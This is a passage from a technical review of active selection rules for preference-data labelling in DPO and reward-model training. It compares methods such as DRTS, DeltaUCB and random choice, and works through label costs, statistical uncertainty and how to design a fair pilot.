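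The first round gives another indication of the noise. One baseline selects pairs by margin, but if it starts from the reference model, as the formulas imply, all margins should be zero in that round. It still finished the round 1.8 points ahead of random selection on GSM8K, as much as CoAct's selection gained by the end.

Xu and colleagues attribute their margin baselines to Muldrew and colleagues, but their appendix describes labelling the smallest margins, which is the reverse of the original rule. This mistake makes their results more useful here, because they test small-margin selection. Keeping the high-entropy problems and then labelling the smallest margins brought Llama 3 8B to 39.4% on GSM8K, 13.1% on MATH and 14.9% on WebInstruct. This beat random choice and CoAct's own selection on all three tests, with the same number of checked labels. On Qwen3-4B, it beat random choice on two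 of the three. These results support Yang and colleagues' preference for small margins, on a different kind of task and with a much smaller budget.

None of this directly contradicts Oh and colleagues, who found that keeping high-entropy prompts and labelling large-margin pairs doesn't reliably beat random choice in online DPO. The two-stage baseline in ActiveDPO was also unreliable. The positive results come from rules that favour new gradient directions or small margins. Rules that select large quality gaps among responses from many different models are a separate case, because those gaps reflect real differences between the models.

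CoAct's results qualify the claim that strong models leave selection little to improve, since a strong model can still benefit from selection if the task is hard enough for it. After four rounds on GSM8K, the best and worst methods were only 1.3 points apart with Qwen3-4B, compared with 9.0 points with the weaker Llama 3 8B, but Qwen3-4B had started at 88% on that test. On WebInstruct, where Qwen3-4B started at 36%, the gap was 9.8 points, and entropy with small margins finished 8.4 points ahead of random choice.

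## One pipeline, many selection rules

The experiments described so far used different models, raters and tests, so comparing their results can't show which selection rule is best. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested nine rules with the same prompts, candidate responses and judge.

Their pipeline handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families each write a response to every prompt.
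2. An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen public reward model gives each response a mean reward and an upper and lower bound.
3. The selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. A language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, decides which of the two is better.
5. The ensemble retrains on the labels collected so far.

Every prompt gets exactly one pair, so the rules choose only the responses. The main test used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average wins. There is no simulated rater noise, so even a near-tie gets a definite label. The judge is also one of the 30 models that write responses, so a preference for its own style could have influenced some labels.

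The researchers use the ensemble only to build the dataset. They then train new models on it, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which has had instruction tuning but no preference training. They train one copy with DPO and average its scores on four benchmarks: GSM8K for mathematics, IFEval for following precise instructions, TruthfulQA for factual knowledge, and AlpacaEval 2. They train another copy as a reward model and test it on RewardBench 2.

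### The delta learning hypothesis

Two of the nine rules are new, and both come from an idea that Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested on language models in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that preference training can improve a model even if neither response in any pair is better than what the model already writes, as long as one response in each pair is better than the other.

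In one experiment, a response counted as better if it had more bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered that to 4.4. But DPO on pairs with three headings in the preferred response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preferences lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

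Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model can be treated as a direction in a high-dimensional space, where accuracy depends on the angle to the correct direction. In an invented example, one teacher has a cosine of 0.5 with the correct direction, a weaker teacher has 0.3, and the student already has 0.8. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers moves it along the difference between the two teachers. That difference has a component of 0.2 in the correct direction, so it can improve the student even though both teachers are worse. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors, which are unlikely to line up with the student's errors when there are many dimensions. The teachers' errors can still overwhelm the useful part if training goes on too long.

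The hypothesis also suggests a way to build pairs without labels. Geng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters answer each prompt, and always treated the larger model's response as preferred. Training Tulu 3 8B SFT on these pairs raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it on the original Tulu 3 preference data, whose GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000, raised the average to 63.0.

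Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the average quality gap between the paired responses up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse. Both responses in those pairs were much stronger than anything the model in training could write, and the researchers suspect that DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour.

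### Pairing the best with the worst

Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a reward for each response, uniformly between its bounds, and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws a new reward for each response and takes the one with the lowest draw. If the two responses are the same, it repeats the second step.

On the wool-jumper prompt, with bounds one standard deviation either side of the mean, the reward for cold water is between 1.4 and 2.0 and the reward for vinegar is between 1.5 and 1.9. The rewards for the hot wash and bleach are both between −4 and −1. The highest draw is always one of the sensible answers and the lowest is always one of the harmful ones, so DRTS picks each of the four pairs with one sensible and one harmful answer a quarter of the time.

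DeltaUCB involves no random draws. It picks the pair with the highest plausible probability that one response beats the other:

σ(upper bound of the first − lower bound of the second).

Cold water has the highest upper bound, and the hot wash and bleach tie for the lowest lower bound. DeltaUCB therefore compares cold water with one of those two, at a probability of σ(6), or 0.998. Uncertainty still affects both rules, because a response with wide bounds can be a candidate for best or worst.

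A label on such a pair gives the ensemble almost no information. The pair of cold water and the hot wash, for example, has a BALD score of only 0.015 bits. It is useful because another model can learn from it.

MaxMinLCB, a rule from research on dueling bandits, does nearly the opposite. For each response, it estimates the lowest plausible chance of beating each rival and takes the smallest of these as the response's score. It then pairs the highest-scoring response with the rival that produced that score. On the jumper prompt, it compares cold water with vinegar, as double Thompson sampling does.

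The comparison also includes four rules that don't use the ensemble. Random choice takes two of the 30 responses at random. The UltraFeedback rule has the judge score four random responses, then pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen, following Geng and colleagues, always labels the response from Qwen3 32B as preferred over the one from Qwen3 0.6B, without using the judge.

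### Two outcomes, two rankings

The table shows gains over the starting model, which averaged 0.506 on the four benchmarks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. A gain of 0.01 is one percentage point. The last two columns give the judge's average scores for the preferred and rejected responses in each dataset.

| Rule | Mean gain after DPO | Gain on reward benchmark | Preferred response | Rejected response |
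|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| UltraFeedback rule | +0.036 | +0.287 | 4.75 | 3.81 |
| MaxMin | +0.111 | +0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
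| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

After DPO, the four rules that create large quality gaps all gained more than twice as much as random choice, while the three dueling-bandit rules gained no more than half as much. All of these differences are much larger than the 0.008 that Melikidze and colleagues count as significant here.

More than half of DRTS's lead over random choice comes from AlpacaEval 2, where DRTS raised the score by 26 points and random choice raised it by 8. Across the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 8.3 points for DRTS and 3.6 for random choice.

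The rules rank differently on the reward benchmark. Infomax, one of the two worst rules for DPO, scored 0.019 above random choice, just below the 0.02 that the researchers count as significant. DeltaQwen ranked first after DPO but last on this benchmark. DeltaUCB and DRTS did well on both outcomes, but their lead is much less secure on the reward benchmark than after DPO.

When the researchers repeated the two new rules with five random seeds, the average gains on the reward benchmark fell to +0.277 for DRTS and +0.282 for DeltaUCB, close to the +0.278 that random choice scored in its single run. After DPO, the five-seed averages were also lower than in the table, at +0.114 and +0.101, but still more than double the random result.

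Tuning could explain part of the drop. For each rule that uses the ensemble, the researchers tried a grid of 12 settings and kept the one that did best on the same benchmarks they report. If all 12 settings were equally good, the best would still beat the average by about 1.6 standard deviations by chance. Given the variation they measured between seeds, that is 0.02 to 0.04 on the reward benchmark. Random choice has no ensemble to tune, so it did not get this advantage. Infomax and double Thompson sampling did, which makes their poor results after DPO more convincing and infomax's narrow lead on the reward benchmark less convincing.

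The researchers also ran the pipeline on three other prompt sets, one of which combines UltraFeedback with another set. On all four sets, both new rules beat random choice after DPO, while double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice. On the reward benchmark, DeltaUCB beat random choice on every set, by 0.023 to 0.061, which suggests a real but modest advantage. DRTS fell slightly behind random choice on that benchmark for the largest set, which has 272,000 prompts.

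### Why double Thompson sampling won in 2024 and lost here

Wu and Liu designed double Thompson sampling to keep regret low, which means avoiding comparisons that include a poor option. DRTS and DeltaUCB are instead designed to pair a good answer with a poor one.

In the 2026 experiment, double Thompson sampling selected high-quality responses, as it was designed to. Its preferred responses averaged 4.86 out of 5 and its rejected ones 4.58, and both came mostly from large, recent models. DPO then has to raise the probability of one excellent answer and lower that of another. On the jumper prompt, the model would learn to recommend cold water over vinegar, even though vinegar is also good advice, and would learn nothing about bleach.

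In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of many responses. Labels on the leading candidates were directly useful for this task, because a comparison such as cold water against vinegar determines which response the model picks. In 2026, the labels trained a different model, which then had to write its own answers.

The switch to DPO can't be the whole explanation, because double Thompson sampling also lost to random choice on the reward benchmark. A likely reason is that the labels were chosen for one model and used to train another. The 2026 ensemble was built on a network that was already a good reward model, so it could probably recognise most bad responses already and would gain little from labels on them. The fresh reward model started without that training and learned from a dataset with few bad responses. RewardBench 2 covers factual errors, mathematics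 and safety, where recognising bad responses matters. In 2024, the ensemble that chose the pairs was also the one tested, so the labels could correct its own mistakes.

Random choice was also a stronger baseline in 2026 than in 2024, when both responses in a random pair came from one model. The 2026 pool had 30 models, and two responses drawn from it at random differed by almost a full point on the judge's scale, so random pairs provided useful contrasts without a selection rule.

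Varying the model pool produced results that support the emphasis on quality gaps. After DPO, DRTS gained 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, 0.073 with the 15 smallest, and 0.017 with the 15 largest. That last gain was smaller than the gain from random selection with the full pool. When every available response is strong, DRTS can't find pairs with large quality gaps, and it performs about as badly as double Thompson sampling.

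This also limits where the new rules are likely to help. Oh and colleagues took all their candidates from the model in training, which may partly explain why their large-margin rule did no better than random choice. A single model's responses rarely differ as much as those from a mixed pool, and the model's implied margins may not track quality. No experiment has tried DRTS on 100 responses from one model, or used the 2026 ensemble to pick the best of 30. Either test would help separate the effect of the candidate pool from that of the final task.

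Infomax failed in DPO for another reason. It favoured small, older models, whose erratic responses made their rewards hard to predict. Its preferred responses averaged only 3.67, so DPO often learned to prefer a mediocre answer to a slightly worse one. Geng and colleagues found that weak preferred responses can still help, but they help less when they are much worse than what the model already writes. Infomax did no harm in reward modelling, perhaps because a reward model doesn't have to imitate the responses it compares.

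### Labels saved, and labels already computed

After DPO, models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs, a label saving of 83% to 92%. The saving would be smaller if random selection had reached its final score well before 60,000 pairs. DRTS and DeltaUCB went on to reach higher scores that random selection never reached under DPO, so the saving at those scores cannot be calculated.

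Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of about a third. Even this may be optimistic, because the five-seed averages suggest that a typical run of the new rules scores about the same as random selection on the reward benchmark. If so, the saving on that benchmark could be close to zero.

The experiment only simulated the label savings. Melikidze and colleagues generated 30 responses to every prompt and had the judge score all of them in advance, then revealed the scores each selection rule needed. They estimate that generation took 600 GPU hours, scoring another 600, and the selection loop 32. A real project would label only the selected pairs. DRTS got slightly better DPO results than MaxMin using two scores per prompt, while MaxMin needs all 30.

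The responses would still have to be generated before a rule could choose among them. Selecting 10,000 pairs this way takes 300,000 responses, whereas labelling 60,000 random pairs takes 120,000. Using the mixed pool of ten models would reduce the 300,000 to 100,000, but performance would drop somewhat.

It's also unclear how much the ensemble's uncertainty contributes. The comparison doesn't include a rule that pairs the responses with the highest and lowest mean rewards. Such a rule would need only one reward model and might work about as well, since the starting network could already tell strong responses from weak ones.

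### DeltaQwen uses no labels at all

DeltaQwen had the highest gain of the nine after DPO, at 0.137, and needed no judge, ensemble or selection loop. It also beat both new rules on the other three prompt sets. For someone who only wants to run DPO on ordinary prompts, the relevant alternative to DRTS may therefore be a rule with no labelling budget, and DRTS saves no labels compared with such a rule.

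Melikidze and colleagues object that AlpacaEval 2 inflates DeltaQwen's average. Without that benchmark, DeltaQwen and DRTS made similar gains on the UltraFeedback prompts, 7.7 and 8.3 points respectively. Melikidze and colleagues also argue that DeltaQwen can work only on subjects its two models learned about in training. That is plausible for specialist fields and less common languages, where a larger model may not be reliably better, but none of the four prompt sets was designed to test it.

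DeltaQwen is more clearly weak on the reward benchmark, where its gain of 0.100 was well under half of what random choice achieved. It came last on every prompt set. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety. Every pair compares the same two models, so a reward model could get most of them right by learning to recognise the larger model's style, which would help little in judging responses from other models.

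Replacing the judge with a reward model doesn't look like an easy way to avoid labels either. In early experiments, the researchers used scores from a public reward model that beat their judge on RewardBench 2, but the models trained on those labels were much worse.

### Changing the training method

The researchers also trained on the same datasets with two alternatives to DPO. IPO is designed to maximise the win rate against a fixed model, and SimPO uses reward margins adjusted for response length. The table gives the mean gain on the four benchmarks.

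| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| UltraFeedback rule | +0.036 | +0.135 | +0.181 |
| MaxMin | +0.111 | +0.151 | +0.148 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

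DRTS had the highest average under IPO and tied for first under SimPO, but its lead over random choice shrank from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. Repeated SimPO runs on a single dataset had a standard deviation of 0.015, so the SimPO lead could easily be due to chance. DeltaQwen fell below random choice under both IPO and SimPO.

Replacing DPO with SimPO on random pairs raised the average score more than replacing random pairs with DRTS pairs under DPO, and it required no new labels. Most of the gain from SimPO came from AlpacaEval 2. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS pairs with DPO had the larger average gain, at 8.3 points compared with 5.7 for random pairs with SimPO.

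Under IPO, double Thompson sampling matched random choice, but nearly all of its gain came from AlpacaEval 2, and the model's score for following precise instructions fell by seven points. Training with IPO on pairs chosen by Infomax ruined the model, cutting its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 75.8% to 0.1%.

These figures are for the full datasets. With IPO and SimPO, random choice needed tens of thousands of pairs to do well, whereas DRTS and DeltaUCB came close to their best scores with far fewer. So selection could still save many labels under SimPO, even though results on the full datasets were similar.

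## Working out whether selection pays in a labelling project

Even a real label saving can lose money, because choosing pairs has costs of its own. Selection pays if

labels avoided × price per label > extra generation and scoring + retraining between rounds + raters' paid waiting + set-up.

If the rule picks two of 16 responses, the project generates and scores 14 that no rater sees. The reward model has to retrain after each batch, and raters may sit idle until it finishes. Set-up also takes engineering time, because the ensemble has to be connected to the labelling tool. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 practitioners, who named set-up overhead and unsuitable tools among the main reasons that active learning disappointed.

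### The same saving at two prices

Suppose a project would need 10,000 labels if it chose pairs at random, and selection cuts this to 7,000. The table compares ten crowd workers, who earn $15 an hour and take two minutes per pair, with ten experts, who earn $125 an hour and take 12 minutes. The 7,000 labels arrive in 14 batches of 500, and the labellers wait an hour on full pay between batches. All these figures are invented.

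| | Crowd labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Price per label | $0.50 | $25 |
| Saved on 3,000 labels | $1,500 | $75,000 |
| Extra generation and scoring | $200 | $200 |
| Retraining, 14 rounds | $280 | $280 |
| Paid waiting, 13 hours for ten raters | $1,950 | $16,250 |
| Set-up | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Net result | −$3,930 | +$55,270 |

With crowd workers, the overhead of $5,430 is more than all 10,000 random labels would cost. With experts, the overhead is about 8% of the $250,000 that random labels would cost, so selection pays if it saves more than about 8% of the labels.

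The waiting adds up to 130 hours of rater time. Avoiding 3,000 two-minute labels saves only 100 hours, so the crowd project loses rater time whatever the wage. The expert project saves 600 hours. A team can avoid most of the waiting by retraining overnight or by choosing the next batch while raters work on the current one, though the second method uses scores that are one batch out of date. Waits in the 33 projects that Romberg and colleagues examined ranged from under a minute to a week. If raters aren't paid to wait, this example breaks even at $1.16 per label.

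When people supply the labels, computing is usually a small part of the cost, even with the 20.2-fold overhead that Oh and colleagues measured. A project with a fixed list of prompts can also shorten the waits by generating its responses in advance, as Melikidze and colleagues did.

### What labels cost in 2025 and 2026

Lambert roughly estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and a label from a language model costs less than $0.01. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference-labelling effort, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per human-labelled pair. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), raters who also explained their choices earned about €15 an hour and were expected to compare six pairs of programs an hour, or about €2.50 per pair.

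The price of an expert comparison depends mostly on how long it takes. The paid lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (2026) typically earned $100 to $150 an hour. Annotators for *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese reward-modelling project, completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. At that pace, a lawyer would cost $20 to $30 per comparison, although ranking three responses gives more information than comparing two.

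Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human-labelled example costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on dividing a 2022 project's crowdworker bill by its number of examples. Their model-made pairs cost $0.0102 each for helpfulness and $0.0194 each for summaries. Nearly all of that was spent on judging, because they sampled 32 verdicts per pair. Writing the prompts and responses for more than 100,000 helpfulness pairs with an eight-billion-parameter model cost about $16.

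At about a cent per label, avoiding 3,000 labels saves about $31, which wouldn't pay for an hour of an engineer's time. A team using model-made labels this cheap might still select pairs to train a better model, but it can't expect to save much on labelling. Model labels aren't always this cheap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates about $0.36 per example with GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the £0.41 it cost to have three crowd workers label the same kind of example.

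Cheap model labels are also an alternative to selection. Banerjee and colleagues trained three language models on human or model-made pairs at equal budgets. Up to $1,000, the model-made pairs always did at least as well. On helpfulness, human pairs overtook the best model-made result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three language models. On summaries, human pairs never matched the best model-made result. However, a language model judged the results, and it agreed with each of two human annotators on only 66% to 78% of 50 comparisons per task.

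Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for detecting hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, using human labels as the test (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*). The 530 actively selected crowd labels cost $44, while GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28. The larger set trained better classifiers on three of four networks. Selecting human labels therefore makes most sense where a project can't trust a model's judgement, which is also where labels tend to be expensive.

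### How uncertain a measured saving is

The 30% saving in the example was assumed, but a real project has to estimate the saving from a gap in accuracy. Suppose a reward model trained on selected pairs scores 65.5% and one trained on the same number of random pairs scores 64.5%, each on its own 5,000 test pairs. The standard error of each score is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 5,000), or 0.67 points. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that, so the 95% interval for the lead is about 1 ± 1.9 points, or −0.9 to 2.9 points.

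If accuracy rises by 2 points each time the number of labels doubles, a method with a lead of g points needs 2^(−g/2) times as many labels to reach the same accuracy. A 1-point lead then means 29% fewer labels, but the interval runs from 63% fewer to 37% more. The figure of 2 points per doubling is also an estimate. At 1 point per doubling, the same lead would mean 50% fewer labels, and at 4 points, 16% fewer.

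Testing both models on the same pairs narrows the interval. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong have a difference of zero, so most of the noise from easy and hard questions disappears.

For instance, the two reward models might disagree on 500 of the 5,000 pairs, with the model trained on selected pairs right on 275 and the model trained on random pairs right on 225. The lead is still 1 point, but the interval shrinks to ±0.9 points. Ten per cent disagreement is near the low end of what Eisenstein and colleagues found between reward models that shared pretraining and preference data. Models trained on different labels probably disagree more.

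| How the two models are tested | 95% interval for a 1-point lead | Labels needed compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| On different pairs | −0.9 to 2.9 points | 63% fewer to 37% more |
| On the same pairs, disagreeing on 20% | −0.2 to 2.2 points | 53% fewer to 7% more |
| On the same pairs, disagreeing on 10% | 0.1 to 1.9 points | 48% fewer to 3% fewer |

These intervals assume that the test pairs are independent, but pairs from the same prompt are not, because a model that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the others. Miller found that accounting for these groups made the standard error up to three times as large on real tests. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does both the paired and the grouped calculation.

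They also leave out the variation between training runs. If accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, using one run per arm adds an uncertainty of about ±2.8 points to the difference. Five runs per arm reduce it to ±1.2 and ten to ±0.9. More runs don't replace a larger test set, since every run is scored on the same test pairs.

Each run has to repeat the selection as well as the training. Retraining on the same selected labels with a new random seed requires no new labels, but it doesn't capture how the rule's choice of pairs would vary if the project started again.

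### Selected examples that models can't learn

A selection rule can also spend the budget on examples from which the model learns almost nothing. The clearest evidence is in *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), which tested eight selection methods on questions about images, using five models and four datasets. Hardly any combination improved on random choice, and some did worse.

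To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the full dataset and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question during training. On 25% to 30% of the questions, that confidence stayed low throughout. Many of these questions required reading text in the picture or knowing something it didn't show, such as what the symbol on a car's bonnet stands for. They call such groups of questions collective outliers.

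Uncertainty scores favoured these questions because the models remained unsure of the answers, and diversity rules favoured them because they were unlike the questions already labelled. BALD didn't avoid them either, because it relies on the assumption that the model could learn the answer in principle. A network that can't read text may still produce varied guesses about a sign, and BALD wrongly counts that variation as uncertainty a label would resolve.

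When the researchers removed the half of the pool that was hardest to learn, selection became two to three times as label-efficient as random choice. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. This is good evidence for their explanation, although selection also had little to gain in the original pool, where going from half the labels to all of them raised accuracy on one dataset by only 2 points. A new project couldn't copy this filter, because it used the labels of the whole pool.

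Hakimi and colleagues tested four selection rules, including entropy and BALD, on a pool they had already filtered to keep only comments about immigration. They found that none reliably beat random choice over ten seeds, and they suggest that the filter had already provided much of the benefit that selection would otherwise bring. Filtering for relevance may therefore make random choice good enough, although filtering out examples that can't be learned may help selection.

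In preference data, the equivalent might be two long proofs that a small reward model can't check, or the wedding toasts if the ensemble's members disagree about them for no good reason. A project can look for the second problem by having another rater label a few hundred selected pairs and a few hundred random ones. If the raters agree on 75% of the random pairs and only 55% of the selected ones (invented figures), the rule is selecting many pairs with noisy labels. This check won't catch the proofs, because experts may agree perfectly on them. For those, the warning sign is that the model still gets similar pairs wrong after training on many of them.

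### Labels that outlast the model

A preference dataset often stays in use after the model that selected it has been replaced. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested this situation by training one model on examples that another had chosen, using three kinds of text classifier and four datasets.

When the same model chose the data and learned from it, selection beat random choice in 60.9% of cases. When a different model learned from the data, the figure fell to 37.5%. On film reviews, for example, one neural network reached 67.2% accuracy with random data and 65.1% with data chosen by an older kind of classifier. These percentages measure only how often selection helped, and many of the other differences were under a point. On a second task, finding names in text, selected data helped both the model that chose it and the new one.

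Those models differed from one another more than today's language models do. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that data selected using one pretrained transformer generally works reasonably well for training another, though this depends on the selection method. Transfer can still fail with preference data. Lin and colleagues found that the best set of pairs for one copy of Gemma-2B was the worst for another.

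In the expert example, suppose the next model learns no more from the 7,000 selected labels than from 7,000 random ones. To match the result of 10,000 random labels, the project must then buy the 3,000 labels it skipped, for $75,000, so selection only postponed that expense. If the selected labels are worse than random ones for the new model, the project must spend more.

### A fair pilot

A large project can measure how many labels selection saves before committing to it. The method that needs the fewest labels is to label a few thousand randomly drawn pairs, hide the labels and let each arm reveal the ones it chooses, as Gleave and Irving did. The team can then repeat both arms many times using only more computation, and use all the labels for training afterwards. But choosing 1,000 pairs from 4,000 is fairly weak selection, so this design may understate the benefit. If the project will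 select among newly written responses, each arm needs its own labels.

Either design should meet these conditions:

- The random arm draws from the same prompts and responses as the selecting arm, after the same filtering.
- Both arms train the same kind of reward model. If one uses an ensemble's average to make predictions, so does the other.
- Both get the same number of attempts at tuning, scored on pairs that are not in the test set.
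- The test pairs are a random sample of what the reward model will have to judge. Selected pairs are unusual by design and would give a misleading score.
- The project's own raters supply the labels. They see pairs from both arms mixed together, without knowing which is which, so that tiredness or a change in standards affects both equally.
- The team fixes the number of labels, the performance measure and the decision rule before the first batch.

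The tuning condition also applies to the choice of rule. Lowell and colleagues found that at least one of their rules beat random choice in 75% of cases, but a project has to commit to a single rule, and individual rules did so in 60.9% of cases, as noted above. Trying several rules in a pilot and reporting the best one's score will overstate the saving, unless that rule is measured again on fresh test pairs.

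If a team fixes the number of labels in advance, it can't check after every batch and quit when selection happens to be ahead. Lowell and colleagues also warn that an early lead doesn't reliably predict a later one, so a short pilot is weak evidence of how a long project will end. Romberg and colleagues found that 39% of the projects they examined stopped when the money ran out. That is a reasonable way to end a labelling project, but it makes the comparison unfair if one arm has more labels than the other by then.

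It also helps to compare two random arms. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model. If two random arms often finish a point apart, a 1-point lead for selection is weak evidence that it helps. The test needs no extra labels if the pool is already labelled. The same pilot can also check the risk to later models by training a different reward model on each arm's labels.

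A cautious team would adopt selection only if the low end of the interval for the saving is above the break-even share. In the expert example that share is about 8%, so even the narrowest interval in the table, which starts at 3%, would fail. To pass, the lead would have to be about 1.1 points. A team that cares only about the average outcome could accept a best estimate above 8%, but it would run a fair chance of losing money.

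The test set can cost more than selection saves. At $25 per label, 5,000 test pairs cost $125,000, while selection saves $75,000 in the 10,000-label project. A pilot this large makes sense if the team needs the test set anyway, or plans to collect perhaps 100,000 labels, where a 30% saving would be worth $750,000.
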